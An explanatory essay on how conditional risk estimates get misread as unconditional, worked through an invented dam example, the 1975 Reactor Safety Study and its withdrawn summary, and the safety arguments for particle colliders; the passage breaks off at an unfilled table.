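# Conditional probabilities in risk models: stating assumptions so that estimates are not read as unconditional

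## What a conditional estimate says

A conditional probability is the probability of an event, assuming that another event happens or that some statement is true. Mathematicians write it P(X|A) and read the bar as "given". Published figures for rare and serious harms, such as a reactor accident, an epidemic or a disaster caused by a new technology, very often have this form. An analyst estimates how likely the harm is in a described situation, and either leaves open how likely that situation is or addresses it elsewhere. If a newspaper, a minister or another analyst then repeats the figure without mentioning the situation, readers may take it as unconditional.

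In an invented example, a ministry owns an old dam and keeps its reservoir full all year. Engineers report that if this policy continues, the dam has a 2% chance of failing in the next ten years, which would be a disaster for the town below. In another chapter, they put the chance that the policy will continue at 30%, because an election is coming and the opposition has promised to change it. The engineers' report doesn't establish the overall chance of disaster, though a hurried reader might take it to be 2% and a more careful one might multiply the two figures to get 0.6%.

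Let X be the disaster and A the continuation of the policy. A is the *condition*, meaning whatever the author supposes true when making the estimate, and the 2% is a *conditional estimate*, P(X|A). An *unconditional estimate* is the author's probability for the event given everything the author knows, without supposing anything more. The engineers have published only a conditional estimate for the disaster.

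### From the conditional figure to the unconditional one

The usual formula for a conditional probability is P(X|A) = P(X and A) / P(A), where P(A) is above zero. If there were 1,000 dams in exactly this position, the ministry would keep the reservoir full in 300 cases, and 2% of those dams, or 6, would fail. The engineers gave no failure rate for the other 700 cases, in which the ministry does something else, so nobody can calculate the total number of failures.

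The rule for the adding up is the law of total probability:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

With the engineers' two figures in place it becomes

P(X) = 0.02 × 0.30 + P(X|not A) × 0.70 = 0.006 + 0.70 × P(X|not A).

The missing term, P(X|not A), can be anything from 0 to 1. At 0 the unconditional probability is 0.6%, and at 1 it is 70.6%. The two published figures are compatible with every value in between. The range is 70 percentage points wide because that is the probability of the cases the 2% estimate leaves out, so refining that estimate would hardly narrow it. If the policy were 95% likely to continue, the same 2% estimate would put the unconditional probability between 1.9% and 6.9%.

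Nobody believes the 70.6%, which would require every dam to fail once the ministry changed course. But rejecting it requires an outside guess about the other 700 cases, and the two readers above made such guesses without noticing. The reader who answered 2% assumed that changing the policy makes no difference to the danger, and the reader who answered 0.6% assumed that every alternative is perfectly safe. The 0.6% is still useful as a *lower bound*, because the true probability cannot fall below it if the two inputs are right.

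Suppose the engineers now fill the gap. They see two alternatives to the present policy. The ministry might lower the water (50% likely, with a 0.4% chance of disaster) or it might raise the water to sell more electricity (20% likely, with a 5% chance of disaster). The law works for any number of cases, as long as they do not overlap and together cover everything:

P(X) = 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.004 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.018.

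The unconditional estimate is 1.8%, which happens to be close to the headline 2%. But more than half of the 1.8% comes from raising the water, a case the headline figure does not cover.

Even when the missing terms are borrowed from elsewhere, every probability in the sum has to rest on the same body of knowledge. If the 2% comes from engineers and the 30% from a political pollster, each may know things that bear on the other's figure. In *On Individual Risk*, a survey of what a risk figure for a single case could mean, Dawid (2018) warns that combining several experts' probabilities is far from straightforward, because the right result depends on how much information the experts share.

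There is sometimes a good reason to leave out P(A). Writers have typically taken the ratio formula as the definition of conditional probability, as Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities*, and this makes a conditional probability look as if it is built from unconditional ones. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2003) argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that the ratio is only a constraint, which applies where all of its terms have values, and that a conditional probability can be perfectly clear even where the condition has no probability at all. One of his cases is a person's own choice. Several of the philosophers he cites hold that someone deciding whether to act cannot sensibly use a probability that he or she will do so. While the minister in charge of the dam deliberates, "30% likely to continue" is therefore of no use to her, and she needs the conditional figure for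 each of her options. The town's insurer is not making the decision, so it can put 30% on the dam policy continuing and wants the 1.8%. A conditional estimate is complete in itself, and for some readers it is the right number, provided that they know what it is conditional on.

### Chains of steps

Analysts often reach a figure like the 2% by breaking the disaster into events that must all happen, and giving each a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones have happened. The rule for such a *chain of steps* comes from rearranging the ratio formula and applying it twice. The probability of A and B together is P(A)P(B|A). Multiply that by the probability of C, given both, and the result is the chain rule:

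P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

For the dam, A is again the continuation of the policy, with a probability of 30%. B is a flood that runs over the top of the dam during the ten years, which has a probability of 20% if the reservoir is full. C is the collapse of the wall, which has a probability of 10% once water from a full reservoir has run over it. The product is 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.006, the 0.6% from before. The last two factors alone give 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, the engineers' 2%.

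From this one calculation, a speaker could correctly report a 10%, 2% or 0.6% chance that the wall collapses, depending on how many of the earlier steps they assume have happened. A listener who hears only the number cannot tell how many the speaker assumed.

The later factors have to be conditional for the multiplication to work. Over all policies and all weather, the wall's chance of collapse is 1.8%, as worked out above. An analyst who used that as the last factor would get 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.018, or about 0.11%, less than a fifth of the right figure, because the 1.8% includes decades in which no flood reaches the top. (Critics of long chains call errors like this the multiple-stage fallacy.) The product also covers only one route to collapse. It leaves out the chance that the dam collapses under a different policy, or in an earthquake with no flood.

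### Whether any probability is unconditional

The definition of an unconditional estimate given above contained the phrase "on everything the author knows". According to an old view in philosophy, this phrase can never be removed, and strictly speaking no probability is unconditional. In *The Meaning of Probability*, the opening chapter of his treatise on the subject, the economist Keynes (1921) holds that probability is a relation between a statement and a body of knowledge. He compares it with distance. A place can be three miles away only from somewhere, and people leave out the starting point because the listener can supply it. In the same way, calling an opinion probable without saying on what evidence is shorthand. Keynes thought that once the evidence is fixed, so is the probability, whatever anyone feels about it, so he did not consider probability a matter of taste.

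If one statement implies another and the first is true, a person may assert the second and forget about the first. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1922) pointed out in *Critical Notices* that this is never allowed with probability, which must always be stated with its evidence. His example is a man who has swallowed arsenic. On that fact alone, he will very probably be dead within half an hour. If he has also taken an emetic, which makes him vomit, the probability drops a good deal, though the first figure is still right for the narrower evidence. Similarly, even if the election passes and the policy continues, nobody may simply announce a 2% chance of disaster at the dam. The same months may have brought news of a crack in the wall, and the engineers estimated P(X|A), not P(X|A and a crack).

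If both figures are correct, why prefer the one based on more evidence? Broad found this question extremely puzzling. Keynes's answer appealed to what he called the weight of an argument, which grows with the amount of relevant evidence even when the probability does not change. Broad suggested that scanty evidence probably covers only a few of the conditions that determine the outcome, and that the unknown conditions may favor the opposite outcome.

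Hájek, starting from the mathematics, similarly treats conditional probability as the basic notion and unconditional probability as a special case of it. He argues that the seemingly unconditional probability of 1/2 that a coin will land heads depends on unstated assumptions about the coin, the toss and the surroundings, and ultimately on the speaker's total evidence. He also quotes the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, who held that every evaluation of probability depends on the "state of information" of the person making it.

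In *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change* (2011), the logician David Makinson argues that even if all probability is in some sense conditional, the conditions may belong to the application of the theory and not to its formulas. He doubts that new mathematics is needed. If every probability had a second slot for its evidence, the function would still depend on a chosen set of possibilities, and a third slot would only push that dependence back a step. He recalls that some philosophers once wanted every "all" in logic to come with an explicit statement of what it ranged over, until people got used to doing without. His view seems right, and it leaves the writer of a risk report responsible for stating the conditions, since the notation will not include them.

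Risk analysts mostly accept, at least in principle, that they should state what their estimates assume. In *Strengthening quantitative risk assessments by systematic treatment of uncertain assumptions*, Berner and Flage (2016) describe the results of any risk assessment as conditional on its background knowledge, which includes the models, data, expert statements and assumptions behind it, as well as the analysts' understanding of the phenomena. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk scientist, writes P(A|K), where K is that background knowledge. Aven (2010) includes K in the description of risk itself, along with the events, their consequences and the probabilities. In *Risk assessment and risk management*, Aven (2016) gives the example of experts who assign a probability of 0.01 to a system withstanding a certain load. Part of their knowledge is in that number and part is in the background from which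 they derived it, so a reader who sees only the number gets only some of the knowledge. A slide in *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* (Aven, 2019) shows only a probability below one in ten million, conditional on an unnamed "assumption", so a reader can't tell whether the small number is reassuring.

Aven's remedy is to report the strength of the knowledge next to the probability. He would have analysts ask, among other things, how reasonable their assumptions are, how much reliable data they have, and whether experts from different schools agree. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same advice to people who test hiring software. It also cautions that a sound and open assessment based on little data rests on weak knowledge, but can still be a better assessment than one with plenty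 of data and undisclosed assumptions.

Every estimate depends on K, so an estimate can be unconditional only in the sense that its author has supposed nothing beyond K. The engineers *believe* that the wall is made of concrete, so that belief is part of K. They only *suppose* that the policy will continue, to see what would follow, since they give it a 30% probability. Written in full, their 2% estimate is P(X|A and K), and their unconditional estimate of 1.8% is P(X|K).

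It is easy to mistake a condition (A) for background knowledge (K). Suppose the engineers assume throughout that the spillway gates will open when needed, and mention this only once, in an appendix. If they are practically certain that the gates will open, treating this as background does no harm. If they would put the probability at 90% when asked, the assumption is a condition, and even the 1.8% is conditional by their own judgment. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to ask the author whether the assumption has a probability close to 1.

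### Kinds of condition

Risk figures can be conditional in several ways. The most common condition is the scope of the study. If the engineers modelled floods but not earthquakes, their 2% covers only failure by flood. It can serve as a lower bound on the chance of failure from any cause while the policy lasts, but not as an estimate of that chance. Another kind of condition is that the reasoning is correct. The 2% holds only if the calculation of the wall's strength is sound, and calculations are sometimes wrong.

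People's responses are harder to handle as a condition, because the estimate can change them. A forecast of deaths in the town may assume that nobody moves away. If publishing it frightens half the town into leaving, the forecast will look badly wrong, even though it may have been a good estimate of what would have happened if everyone had stayed.

An estimate can also be conditional on a *scenario*, a course of events that an analyst feeds into a model, such as a particular rise in rainfall over the century. The model's output is a *projection*, which describes what follows if the scenario holds, rather than a prediction of what will happen. Often nobody has assigned the scenario a probability, and the law of total probability cannot give an unconditional estimate until someone assigns probabilities to the possible scenarios. The earlier steps in a chain are also conditions, as with the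 10% for the wall.

A single estimate can depend on all of these assumptions at once. Each assumption also needs an end date. *Managing Assumptions in Climate Risk Assessments Using Assumption-Based Planning* (2025) finds assumptions in the models, data and scenarios of such assessments and in the follow-up. It states that these assumptions need to stay valid for as long as the activity lasts. "If the policy continues" could mean until the next budget or for the full ten years, and the 2% estimate can be right for both only if the extra years add no danger.

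Dawid gives a real example of an estimate that lost one of its conditions. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the number to the website of a testing company, Myriad Genetics, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by the age of 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Jolie met the mutation condition and mentioned it, but the "up to" and the age were missing, and the group's figure was presented as her own risk. Dawid asks whether she or her doctor was right to read it that way, and he doesn't offer a simple yes because he has doubts about individual risk in general.

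Swapping P(X|A) with P(A|X) is a different error from dropping a condition, though the two are easy to confuse. The chance that the dam fails if the ministry keeps to its policy is 2%, but if the dam does fail, the chance that the ministry had kept to its policy is 0.6/1.8, or one in three. Similarly, a statistical test at the 5% level limits the chance of rejecting a correct hypothesis, not the chance that a rejected hypothesis is correct.

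Another mistake is to read P(X|A) as the effect of bringing A about. If the ministry would keep the reservoir full only after inspectors had passed the wall as sound, the 2% applies to sound walls, and keeping the reservoir full behind a weak one could be far more dangerous. Hájek (2014) illustrates the difference with two conditionals. It is easy to accept that if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but much harder to accept that if he hadn't, someone else would have.

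## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

When something has never failed before, engineers can work out the probability that it will fail from its parts, as the engineers at the dam did with their chain of steps. *Probabilistic risk assessment* applies this method to whole industrial plants. Analysts list the sequences of events that could end in an accident and combine the probabilities of the steps in each sequence. GAO (1983), the audit office of the US Congress, described it as a systematic way of examining complex technical systems to identify the risks they pose.

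According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the first full-scope use of the method was its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 1972 (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Rasmussen's team of about 60 people took three years. About 50 commercial plants were running in the United States and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity, so the team could not measure the risk and had to estimate it.

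### Event trees and fault trees

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because its radioactive waste products continue to decay. If the cooling fails for long enough, the core melts. The team concluded that only melting could release large amounts of radioactivity, so it worked mostly on how a core could melt and what would follow.

An *event tree* runs forward from a first failure. In the main report's simplified example, a large pipe breaks in the cooling system. Analysts list the systems that affect what happens next, in the order they come into play: electric power, emergency core cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the plant, and the containment building. The tree splits in two at each system, which either works or fails. Four systems give 16 paths, but some are impossible. Nothing else can work without electricity, so analysts can prune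 the branches that follow a power failure, which cuts the number of paths by about half.

Each remaining path is an accident sequence, and analysts calculate its probability with the chain rule. The emergency cooling might fail more often when the containment's water sprays have already failed, so its failure probability can differ between paths.

To find those figures, the team mostly used *fault trees*, which work backward from a failure to its causes. Safety equipment needs both alternating current to drive it and direct current to control it. Losing either disables the equipment, so if each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is very nearly 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so here the analyst multiplies instead of adding. The tree continues down to pumps, valves and human mistakes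 for which failure records exist. Reactors had not run long enough to supply most of these records, so the team borrowed data from other industries, such as chemical works and coal- or oil-fired power stations. It treated most of the failure rates as uncertain by a factor of three to ten in either direction.

### One accident in numbers

One of the more important accident sequences for the pressurized-water reactor in the NRC's study begins when the plant loses its outside electricity supply, which happens about 0.2 times a year. The normal system for removing heat depends on that supply and stops too. A backup system should then deliver cooling water, but it fails with a probability of 0.00015. If it fails, cooling can be restored only if the outside supply returns within about an hour, and the probability that it does not is 0.2.

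0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006

The core therefore melts in this way about six times in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). In about half of these cases, power returns within one to three hours, soon enough for the containment's safety equipment to limit the release. That leaves three in a million, and pressure bursts the containment in about 60% of those, so this sequence produces a large release roughly twice in a million reactor-years.

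The probability of 0.00015 applies only when the outside supply has failed. When the supply is working, the backup system's failure probability is 0.00004, and an analyst who used that number in the chain would get 1.6 in a million, about a quarter of the right answer. The backup system's electric pumps need the diesel generators when the grid is down. At this plant two reactors shared one of the generators, so when both lost the grid, one of them also lost part of its backup.

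### The headline results

The team added up the probabilities of the most important of about a thousand sequences that ended in a melted core. Its tables give a total of about 6 melts in 100,000 reactor-years for the pressurized-water plant and about 3 in 100,000 for the boiling-water plant. The country had about twice as many pressurized-water plants as boiling-water plants, so the average is about 5 in 100,000, or one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980, this means a one in 200 chance of a melt each year.

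Most melts would kill nobody outside the plant within a year, and only about one in 170 would kill more than ten people. For 100 reactors, the team put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year. In the executive summary, they wrote that this "coincides with the probability that a meteor would strike a U.S. population center" and kill 1,000 people. They put the yearly chance that someone living near a reactor would die in such an accident at one in five billion.

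### What the figures depended on

The total covers only the sequences on the list, so strictly it is a lower bound. In an addendum to the main report, the team wrote that it did "not purport" to have included every conceivable accident, but argued that a systematic search would have found the ones that mattered. The NRC's regulatory staff had been less sure when they reviewed the draft of August 1974. They judged that the team had generally overestimated accident probabilities by being too cautious, but had not addressed all the accidents it should have.

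Rasmussen's team regarded failures with a common cause as the most uncertain part of its work. Two safety systems that each fail with a probability of 0.001 will fail together once in a million times if their failures are independent, but once in a thousand times if whatever disables one always disables the other. The team had little evidence about which figure was closer to the truth for two systems in an earthquake. It chose a value between them, about 3 in 100,000, and allowed for an error of a factor of 30 either way.

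In March 1975, before the study was finished, a fire damaged electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team had earlier judged, without calculating, that fires added little to the risk. After the fire, it estimated that similar fires might cause about one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years, about 20% of the total from all other causes, and decided that this was small enough to fall within the existing uncertainty.

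The estimate of one in 20,000 also leaves out sabotage, so it covers only accidents. The team found no convincing way to give sabotage a probability, although it thought, perhaps reasonably, that a nuclear plant would be hard to sabotage and that saboteurs could cause nothing worse than the largest accident it had already considered.

The estimates were also limited by the reactors they covered. The team studied two plants in detail, Surry 1 in Virginia and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to 100 reactors. It expected this to overstate the risk, since most of the 100 would be newer and designed to stricter rules. But it noted that the expected improvement in safety depended on competent regulators and continued safety research, and it advised against using the results for more than 100 reactors or for longer than five to ten years.

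Finally, the death tolls depend on the assumption that the authorities would have some warning and would evacuate people downwind, out to about 25 miles. The team based the assumed speed of evacuation on records of earlier emergencies, none of them nuclear.

### The main report and its summary

The executive summary was 12 pages long and far easier to read than the main report with its eleven appendices. It included only some of the report's conditions.

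| Condition | Main report | Executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Complete list of sequences | Claim to cover the significant accidents, not all accidents | Statement that nobody can prove the list complete, but that a serious omission is unlikely |
| Common causes | The most uncertain area of the study | No mention |
| Sabotage | Outside the estimate | No mention |
| Plants studied | One plant of each type | The two types, with no mention that the team studied only one plant of each |
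| Sites | Warning not to use the death-toll curves for a particular site | No such warning |
| Later reactors | Limit of 100 reactors and five to ten years | Warning not to scale the figures up to 1,000 reactors in 2000 |

The summary also mentions evacuation, in two sentences. The team allowed a factor of five either way on the probabilities, and gave this range of error in small notes under the graphs but not beside the one in 20,000 figure or the comparison with meteors.

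That comparison also depends on counting only deaths within about a year of the accident and leaving out later deaths from cancer. According to the tables in the main report, 100 reactors would have a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that causes at least 170 cancer deaths a year from about 10 to 40 years afterward, or about 5,000 in total. The same tables list fewer than one early death at that probability. If the later deaths are counted, an accident that kills 1,000 people is at least 100 times as likely as the meteor.

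The summary states the condition in a footnote and gives the 170 cancer deaths a year on the page after the meteor comparison, so readers have to connect the two themselves. For the worst accident in the study, the summary gives the 3,300 early deaths, but only the main report gives the estimate of 1,500 cancer deaths a year, or perhaps 45,000 over thirty years.

### The Lewis review and the withdrawal

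The NRC publicized the results without most of these conditions. Its press release of October 1975 repeated the one-in-five-billion figure and described nuclear plants as about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. *Reactor safety study (wash-1400)* (1976), an outside review of the final report, took account of the limits the team had stated but still found several significant areas where the work was deficient or relied on unjustified assumptions.

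After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, particularly its summary, the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed a shortage of data in many places, the lack of any way to quantify common-cause failures, and some doubtful statistics. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure the team had understated the uncertainty.

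A factor of five either way would put the chance of a core melt between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The group said the true range was much wider but did not give its limits. Operating experience could not narrow it much. Rasmussen's team had counted almost 2,000 reactor-years, including military reactors, without an accident that affected the public, and took this to suggest a rate below one in 1,000. The remaining factor of 20, down to one in 20,000, came from the model and its assumptions.

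Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the Lewis Committee's findings with reviews published by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the Reactor Safety Study's average result was most likely 12 times too high, but it agreed with the committee that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues were harsher about the summary. They said it described the report poorly, had lent itself to misuse, and did not show the full consequences of accidents or the uncertainty of the probabilities. Lewis told the commission he thought it had been written as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, not really as a summary, and should never have been attached to the report.

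But the group also praised the study for making the discussion of reactor safety more rational and for mapping out many accident sequences. The group thought that, given enough data, event trees and fault trees were the best tools available for quantifying such accidents.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. The commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary" in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. Anyone at the agency who sent out the study or its summary now had to enclose the Lewis report and the new statement, so readers received the conditions along with the numbers, more than three years after the study was published. Staff who compared nuclear risks with others had to mention the wide uncertainty and point out how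 hard it is to be confident in a probability far below what experience can confirm.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

Rasmussen's team had counted about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation by 1975, with about 50 plants running, so the total by early 1979 was at least 400. If the study's central estimate of one melt every 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of at least one melt in 400 reactor-years was about 2%. At one every 4,000, the pessimistic end of the team's range, the chance was nearly 10%. The accident is therefore evidence that the central estimate was too low, and it fits more easily with the wider range that the Lewis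 group had in mind. But a single event cannot establish a rate, and this reactor came from a different manufacturer than either of the two reactors in the study.

The team's event trees included relief valves that fail to close, so the accident does not show that the list of sequences had missed something fundamental. The team had also found that small leaks of cooling water were the largest cause of melting in the pressurized-water plant it studied, and that human error was the main cause of failure in several safety systems. The containment held and the health effects were small, as the team had predicted for most melts. The largest loss was the reactor itself, which the study's figures for property damage explicitly excluded.

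Near misses provide more evidence than core melts because there are more of them. In 1982 the NRC published a study that screened 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 52 events that had significantly raised the risk of core damage, according to *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire ranked second. Rasmussen's team had left events like the Browns Ferry fire out of its total.

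### Recording and testing assumptions

The NRC kept using the method and later updated the study's results in another large assessment, NUREG-1150. Lewis and colleagues had criticized how Rasmussen's team answered its reviewers. This time, the NRC set up a special committee of American and foreign experts in June 1989 to review the work.

Present US practice also requires analysts to test their assumptions. In an early example, the 1975 study team noted that the steel vessel around the core would have to burst at least 100 times more often than estimated to affect the chance of a melt. A reader who doubts the estimate can see how wrong it would have to be to matter.

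The NRC asks analysts to run this kind of test routinely in NUREG-1855, its guide to uncertainty in these assessments, revised in 2017. The guide distinguishes uncertainty about the input numbers, about the choice of model, and about what the assessment leaves out. Where experts have no agreed model, analysts must choose one and record the choice as an assumption. An assumption is *key* if a reasonable alternative could change the decision, which analysts check by rerunning the calculation with the alternative. Regulatory Guide 1.200, revised in 2020, covers what makes an assessment good enough to use, and Regulatory Guide 1.174, revised in 2018, gives the thresholds for decisions.

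Suppose a plant's owner wants to test a pump less often and calculates that this would raise the chance of core damage by 0.5 in a million per year. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, an increase below one in a million per year is very small, and the owner does not normally have to calculate the plant's total risk. But the model assumes that operators would start a spare pump within ten minutes. If they took twenty, the increase would be three in a million, and the owner would have to show that the total is below one in 10,000. The application has to address this key assumption openly. If the model leaves out fires, the owner can add them, show with a deliberately pessimistic calculation that they hardly matter, or limit the change so that fires cannot affect it.

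This procedure tests only assumptions that somebody has recognized as doubtful. UCS's *Nuclear Plant Safety Risks* criticizes later plant studies for assuming that equipment does not deteriorate with age, that reactor vessels cannot fail and that workers make few mistakes. An analyst who treats such assumptions as background knowledge will never test the alternatives.

### Comparing designs and finding weak points

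Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment often reply that its main use is to compare designs and find weak points, so the accuracy of its absolute figures matters less. The NRC took much the same position in 1979. It told its staff not to make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision, but allowed them to use the numbers to compare alternative designs if they considered the Lewis group's criticisms.

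The best example in the study is a pair of valves at Surry. They separated the reactor's cooling water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from emergency pipes built for 600. If both valves failed, the pipes would almost certainly burst outside the containment, giving radioactivity a direct path into the open air. The team estimated that this would happen four times in a million reactor-years, about half the probability of the second-worst class of release. One valve could fail without anyone noticing, leaving only the other to hold back the water. The team calculated that testing each valve every month would make the accident about 20 times less likely.

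That advice would be sound even if the estimate of four in a million were badly wrong. If the true failure rate of such valves were higher, monthly tests would still catch a broken valve before the second one failed. More generally, an error that multiplies the risk of two designs by the same factor cancels out when an analyst divides one risk by the other.

The defense fails when the error affects some designs more than others. In a model that omits fires, a design with all its cables in one room may rank above a safer one, in which case the omission that made the total too low also makes the ranking wrong. Some decisions also need the absolute figure. The Atomic Energy Commission had started the study partly to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, and a ranking of valves would not have helped Congress decide whether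 to renew it.

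## The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider

The engineers who assessed reactors could look up how often pumps and valves break. No such records exist for estimating the chance that a physics experiment will destroy the Earth, so the case that a particle collider is safe rests on arguments. Any resulting probability holds only if those arguments are sound.

A collider accelerates two particle beams to nearly the speed of light and crashes them together, concentrating a lot of energy in a very small space. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. A letter in *Scientific American* raised the possibility that it would create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts. But in the same issue he compared strangelets, another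 hypothetical product of such collisions, to a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, suspected that this comparison had started the public worry.

Wilczek then joined Jaffe, Busza and a third physicist in a safety review. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* sorts the fears into three groups. The first is that a black hole might swallow the Earth. The second is that empty space might be only temporarily stable, in which case a violent collision could tip it into a different state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The third is that a collision might produce a strangelet, a lump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. In the worst case, the strangelet would absorb nuclei until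 it had converted the whole planet into strange matter.

In 2008, as the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) neared completion at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, people raised similar fears, mostly about black holes.

### The comparison with cosmic rays

Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory. A strangelet is dangerous only if strange matter is stable in bulk, very small pieces of it also last, a collision can make such a piece, and the piece has a negative charge, since nuclei repel a positive one. The reviewers thought each of these conditions unlikely.

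Physicists also argue that collisions like the LHC's have happened naturally many times without destroying the Earth or the Sun. Some cosmic rays, which are particles from space, are far more energetic than anything a collider can produce. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a report that CERN commissioned, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays energetic enough to match an LHC collision have hit the Earth since it formed. CERN expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors. The Earth has therefore undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs, and the Sun about a billion.

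In 1999, Dar and colleagues described a gap in the comparison between cosmic rays and colliders. A cosmic ray hits stationary matter, so whatever it produces keeps moving very fast. In a collider the beams meet head-on, and a new particle might end up almost at rest. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it next hit a nucleus, so the Moon could have survived billions of years of cosmic rays even if slow strangelets are deadly.

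Dar and colleagues therefore looked at the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would gather in the gas that forms stars and later destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. A typical galaxy has only a few supernovae in a thousand years. They calculated from this rate that each gold collision has less than a one in ten billion billion chance of making a dangerous strangelet. At 20 billion collisions a year, that puts the risk from RHIC below one in 500 million per year.

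This bound also depends on an assumption about how long strangelets live. Jaffe and colleagues note that if strangelets survive for more than about a ten-millionth of a second but decay before they reach a star, the supernova evidence does not apply to them, and a strangelet made at RHIC could still live long enough to do damage.

People also misread the bound as an estimate. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that it only limits how high the risk can be, and that the true risk may well be zero. Dar and colleagues themselves wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but the bound cannot support that claim, because a yearly risk of one in 500 million gives a 63% chance of disaster over that period.

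The first version of the RHIC review contained a similar mistake. It described bounds as weak as about one in 10,000 over ten years as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, a revised version dropped the phrase and relied mainly on theory. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiment partly based on the first version, and Brookhaven's website still referred readers to that version in April 2003.

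### Black holes and dense stars

According to some theories with extra dimensions of space, the LHC could make microscopic black holes. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) give three reasons not to worry about them. The second reason applies if the first fails, and the third applies if the second fails.

The first is that such black holes should evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation. Most physicists accept that this radiation exists, but no experiment has directly detected it.

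If the black holes don't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made such black holes too, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of the charged ones with no visible harm. This argument wouldn't apply to black holes that lost their charge, but the process by which they would lose it relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so anyone who doubts the radiation has reason to doubt the loss of charge as well.

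Giddings and Mangano then suppose that the black holes are both stable and neutral. A fast neutral black hole from a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop it. The growth rate of a trapped black hole would depend on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. If this distance is below about 20 nanometers, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to do any harm. If it is above about 1.5 nanometers, black holes would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every distance. Giddings and Mangano also assume the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

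Ellis and colleagues concluded that there is "no basis for any conceivable threat" from the LHC. Neither they nor Giddings and Mangano gave a probability. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the legal scholar Eric Johnson found no published odds of a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but reports that Mangano once mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

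### If the argument is flawed

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008; journal version 2010) argues that a report's risk estimate cannot fully account for the chance that the report's own argument is wrong. The estimate is P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe X given that the argument is sound (A). This is true even if the report concludes that a disaster is impossible, because a probability of zero given A does not determine the probability of X if A is false.

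In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader thinks a catastrophe very unlikely even then, and puts that at one in a thousand too. The law of total probability gives

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001000999,

which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report had given one in a trillion, or 10⁻⁴⁰, the answer would still be about one in a million.

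The table keeps the report's one in a billion and varies the reader's two inputs. The entries are chances in a billion.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Flaw: 1 in 10,000 | Flaw: 1 in 1,000 | Flaw: 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
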